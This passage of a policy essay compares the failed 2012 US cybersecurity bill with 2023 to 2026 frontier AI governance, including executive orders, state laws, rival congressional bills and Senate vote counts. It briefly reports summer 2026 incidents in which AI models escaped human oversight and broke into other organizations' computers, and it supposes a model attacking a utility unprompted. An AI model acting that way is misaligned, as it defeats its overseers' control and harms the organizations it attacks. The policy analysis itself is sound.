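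Companies have a fair complaint about overlapping rules. A pipeline terminal at a port might have to report one attack to the Coast Guard "without delay", to CISA within 24 hours under TSA's rule, and to CISA again within 72 hours under CIRCIA, and each rule defines an incident differently. Some industry participants told GAO in 2025 that compliance took up to half of their cybersecurity staff's time. They had an interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have checked the figure, but it is some evidence for Ridge's 2012 prediction that compliance would displace security.

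The Trump administration has taken the companies' side. Its national cybersecurity strategy of March 2026 aims to "promote common-sense regulation", and the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration wants CIRCIA to fit industry's preferences. A separate order requires agencies to cut regulation generally, which might delay or narrow both unfinished rules. In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

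This is not a return to the old partnership, because in 2025 the administration abolished the advisory council through which companies and agencies had planned together since the Bush years. The Department of Homeland Security did not propose a replacement until July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

### Old powers and new laws

| Measure | Legal basis | Result |
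|---|---|---|
| TSA directives, 2021 | Emergency power in a 2001 law | Binding, with repeated renewals |
| CIRCIA, 2022 | New law | No duty to report until a final rule takes effect |
| Systemically important infrastructure, 2022 | Needed a new law | Congress dropped it |
| EPA water memo, 2023 | New interpretation of an old inspection rule | A court suspended it; the EPA withdrew it |
| TSA regulation, proposed 2024 | The same 2001 law, through the ordinary process | Unfinished in June 2026 |
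| Coast Guard rule, 2025 | Maritime security law, amended in 2018 | Binding in stages until July 2027 |

Agencies issued every security standard that lasted in this period, using powers Congress had granted before the Colonial attack. After the attack, Congress agreed only on reporting requirements.

A clear statute helped but did not guarantee a result. CIRCIA has the clearest mandate but has not yet bound any company, while TSA's directives took effect within weeks. TSA stretched its authority in one sense, by keeping emergency rules in force for five years. But the 2001 law expressly let it skip public comment, and TSA revised the directives when pipeline companies objected. The EPA had no such exemption, and it needed the states to carry out inspections, which gave them a reason to sue.

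New interpretations of old laws are also easy to undo. In January 2025, after the Chinese "Salt Typhoon" intrusions into telephone companies, the Federal Communications Commission interpreted a 1994 wiretapping law as requiring carriers to secure their networks. It reversed that interpretation in November.

The timing suggests that attacks are most likely to lead to mandates when the public feels their effects. Shamoon and the attacks on bank websites changed no votes in the bill's favor in 2012, but TSA issued a binding rule within three weeks of the Colonial attack, which left drivers waiting for gasoline. This is only one case, and by 2021 officials had also dealt with years of ransomware. Still, it seems very unlikely that TSA would have acted that month without the Colonial attack.

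### The information-sharing law

Congress has had trouble keeping the 2015 information-sharing law in force, although it was the cybersecurity law business groups had wanted most. Congress revived the law in November 2025, let it lapse again briefly in early 2026, and then extended it to the end of September.

A stopgap funding bill then extended the cyber information-sharing law to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law through 2035 by attaching the extension to the defense authorization bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

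Few people in the dispute over renewing the cyber information-sharing law want to regulate infrastructure. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech. Paul also opposed the law in 2015. On December 5, 2026, the law was still in force but due to expire in six days.

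## 2023 to 2026: frontier AI, from voluntary commitments to competing bills

### Promises, an order and its repeal

Federal policy on frontier AI began with voluntary commitments from companies, as cybersecurity policy had in 1998. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised at the White House to test their most capable models before release, partly through outside experts, to protect the models from theft, and to publish reports on what the models could do. Eight more companies joined that September. The promises carried no penalties, and each company decided how much testing was enough.

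On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and share the results of their safety tests. Obama's 2013 order could not impose such a duty. Biden's authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. The order also planned duties for cloud companies that rented computing power to foreign developers.

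These duties ended on January 20, 2025, when Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but the new administration did not want to use it this way. It also turned the AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Liu describes this change as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security.

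### The states go first

California passed the first state law aimed at frontier developers, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

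The company still writes its own framework, so it can set weak standards. But it has to publish the framework, and California can penalize it for breaking its own rules. A company that used the NIST Framework could keep its target private and abandon it at any time.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, puts similar duties on large developers from January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A developer that must report the same incident in both states will face two deadlines, a small version of the overlap that infrastructure companies complain about. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill shortly before the first federal draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

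CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the states agreed on the broad outline of frontier regulation but not on key definitions or on which companies to cover. Disagreements over such details have often blocked legislation. The differences between states also give developers a reason to want a federal law, provided it replaces the state ones. Infrastructure companies had much less reason to want one in 2012, when hardly any state regulated their cybersecurity.

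### How the 2026 order works

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House prepared an executive order in response, but Trump canceled the signing planned for May 21. He told reporters he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The final order cut the government review proposed in the earlier version from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

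Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Section 3 of the text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the review program. It works in four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models exceed it. These are "covered frontier models".
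2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building will count as covered.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses first.

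The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on October 31, the government could have it from October 1. If officials then found that the model could break into the controls of a water system, they could warn the utility, help it repair the flaw and ask the developer to wait, but the order gives them no power to require a delay.

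Coverage depends only on cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the program unless it was also good at hacking. In one respect the test is better than the 10^26 computing threshold in Biden's order, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. But the new threshold is classified, whereas Biden's was public. The February 2012 bill's definition of covered infrastructure, which the Chamber complained was too vague, was also public.

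Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" shall be construed to authorize a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This is narrower than a ban on mandatory licensing, which is how the provision is usually described. An agency cannot cite section 3 as its authority for a license, but section 3(c) does not stop it from using another law to keep a model off the market, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. Obama's 2013 order had a similar limit.

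### What "voluntary" has meant so far

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers and applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, but a service open to anyone online cannot easily exclude foreigners, so the controls can also work as a domestic ban. The withdrawal was temporary, and Anthropic released a new version of Fable in November.

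On June 26, two weeks after the controls, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly.

This account comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that frequently criticizes Trump. The think tank argues that the program is voluntary in name only, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It also sees a "stark contradiction" between the export controls and the order. The controls do contradict the order's spirit, but section 3(c) is worded so narrowly that the Commerce Department probably did not violate it.

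Whether this counts as licensing depends partly on how the word is defined. OpenAI's planned open launch was legal, and the company could have refused the request. But it had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market, so it is hard to believe it felt free to refuse. One ban and one delayed launch are only two cases, but they show that officials can get much of the effect of a license without a licensing law.

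A real licensing law would also limit officials, normally by requiring them to publish the standard, decide by a deadline and let the company appeal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competing companies alike. The Center for American Progress has reason to worry about unequal treatment, because the Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February that included an attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

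In September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement when Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

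By early December the accord had deadlines. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. This is more demanding than the NIST Framework, which required no outside check. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and the auditors will start work before the control standards are due.

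### From the Great American AI Act to three rival bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a discussion draft of a broad federal AI law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It has the same date as Trump's order, June 2. The draft covered topics from workforce training to cybersecurity, but the main dispute was over how it treated frontier developers and the states.

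The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

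Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Liu cites as a precedent the consumer privacy bill that the Obama administration drafted in 2015. Companies thought it too strict and advocates thought it too weak, partly because it would have overridden stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored it.

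Obernolte and Trahan avoided that outcome by narrowing their proposal. In July they introduced the part on frontier developers separately, as the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally. The department would license independent verification organizations to check the very largest developers.

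*FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. A developer that hid an incident for 30 days could therefore owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of California's law. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal law.

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce an AI "kill switch"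 bill (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026), using a label that Lieberman had spent two years trying to shake off his cybersecurity legislation. Senators told Stanciuc's publication that none of the bills was moving.

The stronger bills came after the November elections. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, which no longer carries Obernolte's name, though she says they are still talking.

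*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three bills. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes the June draft and Trump's order.

| | 2026 AI order | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
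|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that volunteer models above the NSA's cyber threshold | Frontier developers, with a separate category for large ones | Frontier developers | Developers of the most advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Who writes the standard | NSA and other agencies set the threshold; no safety standard | Mainly developers, in their own safety frameworks | No binding federal safety standard | The new regulator, through its approval process | The government |
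| Whether compliance is required | No | Yes | Yes, but with no federal safety standard to meet | Yes; no release without approval | Yes, with civil penalties |
| Who checks | Federal agencies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a firm gains | Early federal testing; a say in choosing partners | Three years' relief from state laws on AI development | Little beyond a federal process | Permission to release | Permission to deploy, but more liability |
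| Effect on state law | None | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | Leaves stronger laws alone | Leaves stronger laws alone | Leaves stronger laws alone |

If a developer trained a model today that could find unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids, it could choose whether to offer the model to the government for 30 days. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an independent organization would check the developer's work, and the government could intervene if the model looked dangerous, but the model would not have to pass a federal safety standard. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not release the model until the regulator approved it.

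Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff working inside the developer would test a model before the developer deployed it, even internally. Testing before internal use matters because a model that can attack a power grid is dangerous as soon as the developer runs it on its own systems. If the model later broke into a utility without anyone telling it to, the developer would be liable for the damage.

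The SAFE AI Act would also give CAISI a power with no equivalent in the 2012 bills, which exempted commercial software. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

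The draft's main weakness is its schedule. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028.

None of the three bills offers companies much in return for complying. The sponsors of the 2012 bills at least promised protection from punitive damages. Preemption of state laws was the obvious reward for AI developers, but it has shrunk with each new proposal. The June draft would suspend a class of state laws, the July bill would suspend fewer, and the December bills would leave the stronger ones in force. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Narrower preemption may be good policy, but it removes the main thing companies wanted from a federal law.

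### The draft Anthropic circulated

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) described the reaction. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act, the draft would not have required evaluators to have a license. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic admitted this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

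Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They had a good case on licensing and state law, but the court requirement is more debatable. Going to court would be slow in an emergency, and "imminent" is hard to prove about a model that nobody has released. But Anthropic had lost access to its own market in June through an administrative decision, so it had reason to want a judge involved. The Center for American Progress, which is not an industry group, also wants any federal power to restrict models to come with judicial review, though it would let the executive act first for a limited time.

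### What companies and advocates want

OpenAI has asked for federal rules too. In March 2025 it proposed that companies work with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state AI laws in exchange. Its 2026 blueprint for a federal framework went further. It proposed evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which presumably means that federal agencies would buy only from developers that met the requirements. In early December Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

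The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint's most important requirements rely on testing methods and other groundwork that do not exist yet, so policymakers would have to build these first and in the right order. The same objection applies to any bill that depends on audits, and to the auditors the six companies are supposed to hire by December 31. The July 2012 bill's timetable had a similar fault.

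Anthropic's record is less consistent than its reputation for caution might suggest. It endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, but a year later it was circulating a federal draft that would have overridden some state laws. These positions are compatible if the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces, but the advocates who read the leaked draft did not think it was.

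The US Chamber of Commerce has also taken more than one position. In March 2023 a commission it had set up warned that failing to regulate AI would harm the economy, and recommended a risk-based framework built on existing laws. In 2025 the Chamber supported a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. An organization that wants uniform national rules has some reason to support a federal AI law, but much less if states can still add their own rules.

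AI companies and investors are funding both sides. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger ones.

Safety advocates set out their minimum demands in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16. The signatories on the list from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for three things:

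- binding safety standards that the government writes, not the companies
- mandatory, independent evaluation of advanced models and of how companies develop them
- a federal minimum that states may exceed

The letter called the companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward, but said they went "only as far as tech companies will allow". The letter's argument relied heavily on that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight and broken into other organizations' computers. Rep. Sara Jacobs made the same argument for the SAFE AI Act in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

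The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all three demands. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first. In comments collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, had praised the earlier July version for its "strong auditing provisions" and narrower preemption.

### The votes in the Senate

Republicans hold the Senate by 53 seats to 47, as Raw Story noted in *Red-state revolt hands Democrats the Senate and full control of Congress* (2026). A bill with the support of every Democrat and independent would therefore need 13 Republicans to reach 60 votes and end debate. It would also need floor time from the majority leader, John Thune, who in 2013 cosponsored the bill that left the NIST Framework voluntary. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January.

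They will then face a friendlier Senate. Democrats won control in November, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026), and their caucus will have 56 members, including two independents. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, calculates that if they all vote together, they will need four Republicans to end debate. They needed seven in 2012. If five members defected, as in August 2012 (not counting Reid's tactical vote), they would need nine.

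Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it. In October she published six principles for legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

A Trump veto would be harder to overcome than a filibuster. Overriding it would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House, where NBC estimates Democrats will hold 259 seats. Trump might not veto the MONITOR Act, because it would put into law something his administration has already been doing informally. But the act would also bind him to a procedure, and his order disclaims mandatory licensing.

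Of the four Republicans, Hawley and Kennedy have sponsored AI bills of their own. That does not mean they would vote for someone else's, as Jon Kyl and Lindsey Graham showed in 2012.

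## How far the 2012 defeat is a guide to AI legislation

Writers on AI policy often cite cybersecurity as a precedent, but they mostly mean the 2013 order, the NIST Framework and the information-sharing law, which all came after the Senate votes. Comparisons with the defeated bill itself are mostly inferences from the record.

### Whether voluntary rules harden into law

Liu made the most hopeful comparison in September 2026, when she argued that the 2026 AI order could be the foundation for a later statute, much as the NIST Framework began as voluntary guidance and became binding on federal agencies. Her cautionary example is the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama administration published in 2012 as a voluntary code with seven rights over personal data. The administration always meant to turn the code into law, but its 2015 draft bill, which the Federal Trade Commission would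 have enforced, never had a sponsor.

Liu thinks the difference was who controlled the money. The White House could audit agencies against the Framework, question their budgets and put security terms in contracts. It had no such leverage over companies that collected consumers' data, because "the government isn't Facebook's customer and doesn't fund Google's IT budget". AI developers want federal contracts, so she believes the government could take the cybersecurity route with AI.

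This explains well how the Framework came to bind federal agencies, but the 2012 bill was about power companies and pipelines. Liu concedes that the Framework is still voluntary for private infrastructure as a whole.

The electric grid is a better example for her argument. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, describes how a 1965 blackout that hit more than 30 million people led to the creation of NERC, which wrote voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and NERC asked Congress for the power to penalize violators. Congress agreed in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. So voluntary standards for a private industry did become law, but it took 40 years and another huge blackout.

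Binding rules can also disappear. In 2023 Congress let the legal authority for CFATS expire, so the government can no longer enforce the chemical plant standards that both sides argued about in 2012.

### Whether they relieve the pressure to legislate

*AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines*, a commentary on the companies' July 2023 promises, suggested that such guidelines could ease the pressure for top-down control if companies followed them in good faith. It presented this as a benefit, but supporters of a binding law could see it as a risk.

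The cybersecurity record gives the warning some support. In 2014 the Obama administration, which had asked for stricter rules three years earlier, cited voluntary partnerships as a reason not to write new ones. But the Senate had failed to find 60 votes before the Framework existed, so the Framework probably did not stop Congress from passing a law.

The September 2026 accord is a more direct test. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian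 Cato Institute, welcomed that direction but thought important questions remained open.

The bills became stronger that autumn, which suggests that the accord did not relieve the pressure on Congress. The summer's incidents and the November elections probably explain most of this change, so the accord may still have weakened the bills somewhat. Its text states that it may make sense to turn the companies' steps into law "over time".

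The accord could matter more to Trump, who can point to it when deciding whether to sign a bill. As Stan noted in December, it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so it could look like progress for a long time without producing any findings. BBB National Programs made a similar objection to the June order in *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, even though the organization itself runs self-regulation programs for businesses.

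### "Industry first"

Some writers think government should follow industry because government rules always arrive too late. *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* (Tews 2026), an article for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, offers Project Glasswing as the model. Anthropic used this program to give outside partners access to Mythos so that they could find flaws in software. The partners first asked for secrecy because they feared that published findings would help attackers. By May 2026 Anthropic had decided that secrecy was the greater danger, and it let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public. Tews argues that a federal agency in the same position would have acted too slowly.

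The Internet Governance Project, a research group, goes further and opposes both the June order's review of models and its federal clearinghouse for software flaws. It cites the record of the 2015 information-sharing law. By 2024, participation in the Department of Homeland Security's automated sharing system had fallen 65 percent from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 other participants. One private platform supplied 89 percent of the public collection of threat data.

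These figures are awkward for the Chamber, which in 2012 wanted Congress to pass an information-sharing bill first and drop the standards. They suggest that a lack of legal protection was not the only thing holding companies back. They do not prove that the 2015 law failed, because it also protects companies that share with one another outside the government's system.

The group also says that infrastructure operators have an "existential, bottom-line interest" in protecting their networks. Ridge said almost the same thing in 2012, but an operator still has no reason to count its customers' losses. Glasswing adds the possibility that AI could make protection cheap enough to pay for itself, in which case the operator would buy it without any rule. This is plausible for finding flaws in software, but less so for jobs such as separating an office network from a control room, where someone still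 has to buy and install equipment.

An operator's interest in defending itself is also weak evidence of a developer's interest in testing its models. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that competition pushes developers to cut corners. He cites Anthropic, which dropped its safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in unilateral promises while competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI, which shortened its testing before release. Tews describes Anthropic sharing information responsibly at about the same time, but sharing required little sacrifice from the company, whereas caution about new models might have lost it customers.

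Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025), in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, dispute the idea that rules hold technology back. Their main example is zero trust, a network design that trusts no request until it has been verified. They credit NIST's guidance and federal purchasing with helping it spread. The example shows that rules and invention can coexist, but not that rules made organizations safer. They also praise the law that requires federal agencies to monitor their own security, yet OMB still rated most agencies poorly after years of such requirements.

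Whether government is too slow depends on which power it uses. Ordinary rulemaking is slow. CISA has spent more than four years on its incident-reporting rule, and Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years. Officials acted quickly when they used emergency powers to issue TSA's pipeline directives and impose the export controls on Anthropic's models. They did so by skipping the public process, which was part of the Internet Governance Project's objection to the export controls.

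Tews is closer to the supporters of regulation than the title of her piece suggests. She wants the government to set "minimum floors to prevent the worst outcomes", and a floor that companies must meet is a mandate. The 2012 sponsors also said they would adopt industry's practices where these were good enough.

### Whether dropping mandates wins over opponents

The sponsors gave up their main demand in July 2012 when they removed the penalties, but they got no promise of votes in return, and the Chamber still opposed the bill. This suggests that sponsors of an AI bill would do better to secure votes before making a similar concession.

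Concessions gained the sponsors little in 2012 because opponents expected the mandate to come back later, and Lieberman's own remarks had encouraged that expectation. This does not mean the sponsors should have held out, because the February bill did not have 60 votes either.

The same thing happened in May 2026 to an order that was voluntary from the start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned that morning and reportedly passed on fears that voluntary review could harden into licensing, although the draft expressly disclaimed licensing. Matthew Eggers had made the same argument for the Chamber 14 years earlier, with his phrase "short hop".

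Liu wants officials to design voluntary rules with a later law in mind, but if they say so openly, they give opponents a better reason to fight the voluntary rules.

Trump did sign a weaker order twelve days later. So concessions sometimes work, but this one had to satisfy only one person.

Sponsors of AI bills in Congress can offer companies preemption of state laws, while Lieberman and Collins mostly lacked anything similar to trade. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block models. Thomas sees room for a similar bargain, since companies cannot get preemption without safety advocates and the advocates cannot get enforceable rules if industry blocks every bill. The December bills contain no advance concessions, but they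 do not include this trade either.

### Designs between voluntary and mandatory

A law does not have to choose between a binding federal standard and none at all. Mitch and colleagues studied security rules for chemical plants, nuclear power, electricity, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They then sketched three ways of enforcing security standards at AI companies, and a fourth approach with no enforcement:

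| | Government-enforced standards | Authorization for federal use | Industry certification | Self-regulation with government help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an act of Congress | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who is covered | All developers of high-risk models | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Developers that join | Developers that choose to cooperate |
| Who checks | Government inspectors and test attackers | Outside assessors | Outside assessors | Nobody routinely |
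| Penalty for failing | Fines, suspension, publicity | Loss of authorization | Loss of certificate, publicity | None |
| Expected security | High | Medium | Medium to low | Low |
| Burden on industry | Heavy | Medium | Light | Light |

These designs are meant to stop people from stealing, misusing or tampering with models. That aim is narrower than deciding whether a model is safe to release, but Congress could use similar mechanisms for either.

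The government-enforced version resembles the February 2012 bill with tougher inspections. It would set developers' duties by the computing power they use in training, with the strictest duties above 10^26 operations. In the study's example, fines for critical violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day. A company that took 30 days to fix such a failure could owe $160 million, though the proposal would cap fines at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent. The computing threshold has the same weakness as the one in Biden's 2023 order.

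Authorization for federal use resembles Liu's approach. The White House could set it up through guidance and purchasing rules, without 60 Senate votes. But a developer could avoid the requirements by giving up federal business, and stricter terms would make that more tempting. Industry certification has a different weakness. An industry body without legal authority struggles to discipline its own members, as NERC did before 2005.

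The ratings in the table are judgments, because public data are too limited to show which kind of regime produces the best security. There is better evidence against letting companies certify themselves. When federal officials began auditing health care organizations, they found widespread noncompliance. Audits of defense contractors in 2019 found missing multi-factor authentication, the same weakness that let attackers into Colonial Pipeline. Both versions of the 2012 bill relied on self-certification, so even the mandatory version was probably too weak on this point.

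Thomas proposes that industry and government share control. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress would make every large AI developer join a similar body. Small changes to the rules, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, and a federal agency could reverse them. Larger changes would need approval from the agency, which would have to decide within months. Since every developer would face the same rules, none would lose customers to a less careful rival.

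The July 2012 bill divided the work in a similar way, with industry groups proposing practices and a federal council approving them. Thomas considers his plan the most politically viable form of regulation because it lets companies help write the rules. The Chamber's response in 2012 is a reason to doubt this, because the Chamber objected to a council that could amend industry's proposals, even though the practices would have been voluntary. Thomas's agency would have the final say over rules that every developer would have to obey.

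### What has changed since 2012

Several differences affect whether Congress is more likely to pass a binding law now than in 2012. "Published" means that writers have compared AI with other regulated industries on that point. Applying the comparison to the 2012 bill is always an inference.

| Difference from 2012 | Binding law now | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of developers instead of thousands of owners | More likely | Published |
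| Companies that create the hazard instead of companies under attack | Somewhat more likely | Partly published |
| Some of the companies facing regulation want a law | More likely, though perhaps a weak one | Inference |
| State laws already in force | More likely if the federal law overrides them | Inference |
| Federal leverage through purchasing and export controls | Less likely under Trump | Published for purchasing only |
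| Faster technological change | Less likely in calm periods, more likely after a disaster | Partly published |

The number of organizations a law covers matters because the regulator has to check on all of them. The health privacy rules apply to more than a million organizations, and Mitch and colleagues report that the office enforcing them was at one point down to 60 investigators. An AI regulator could put a team inside each of a dozen developers. Sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act promoted its narrow scope. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said it would focus on only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That makes it harder to object, as Ridge did in 2012, to the burden on small businesses. But Thomas points out that each of these developers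 has unusual political influence.

The companies' role in causing harm should also help AI legislation. In 2012 opponents could portray infrastructure owners as victims whom Washington wanted to punish, but a developer whose model breaks into somebody else's computers is not the victim. The RAND study compares frontier AI with chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where the public would bear most of the loss. Still, companies that create a hazard are not always regulated. Software makers sold the flawed products that attackers exploited, yet they escaped both the 2012 bill and Biden's later attempt to make them liable.

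Business was divided in 2012 too, but supporters such as Cisco and Oracle sold technology that the bill exempted. Some of today's supporters of AI legislation would have to obey it themselves. After the June export controls, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent "statutory process", the Internet Governance Project reports. A pipeline company probably would not have said this in 2012. Republicans are also less united than they were then. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of Trump urged him to require testing of advanced models. But companies that want a law may disagree about what it should say, and Anthropic's own draft disappointed the safety advocates.

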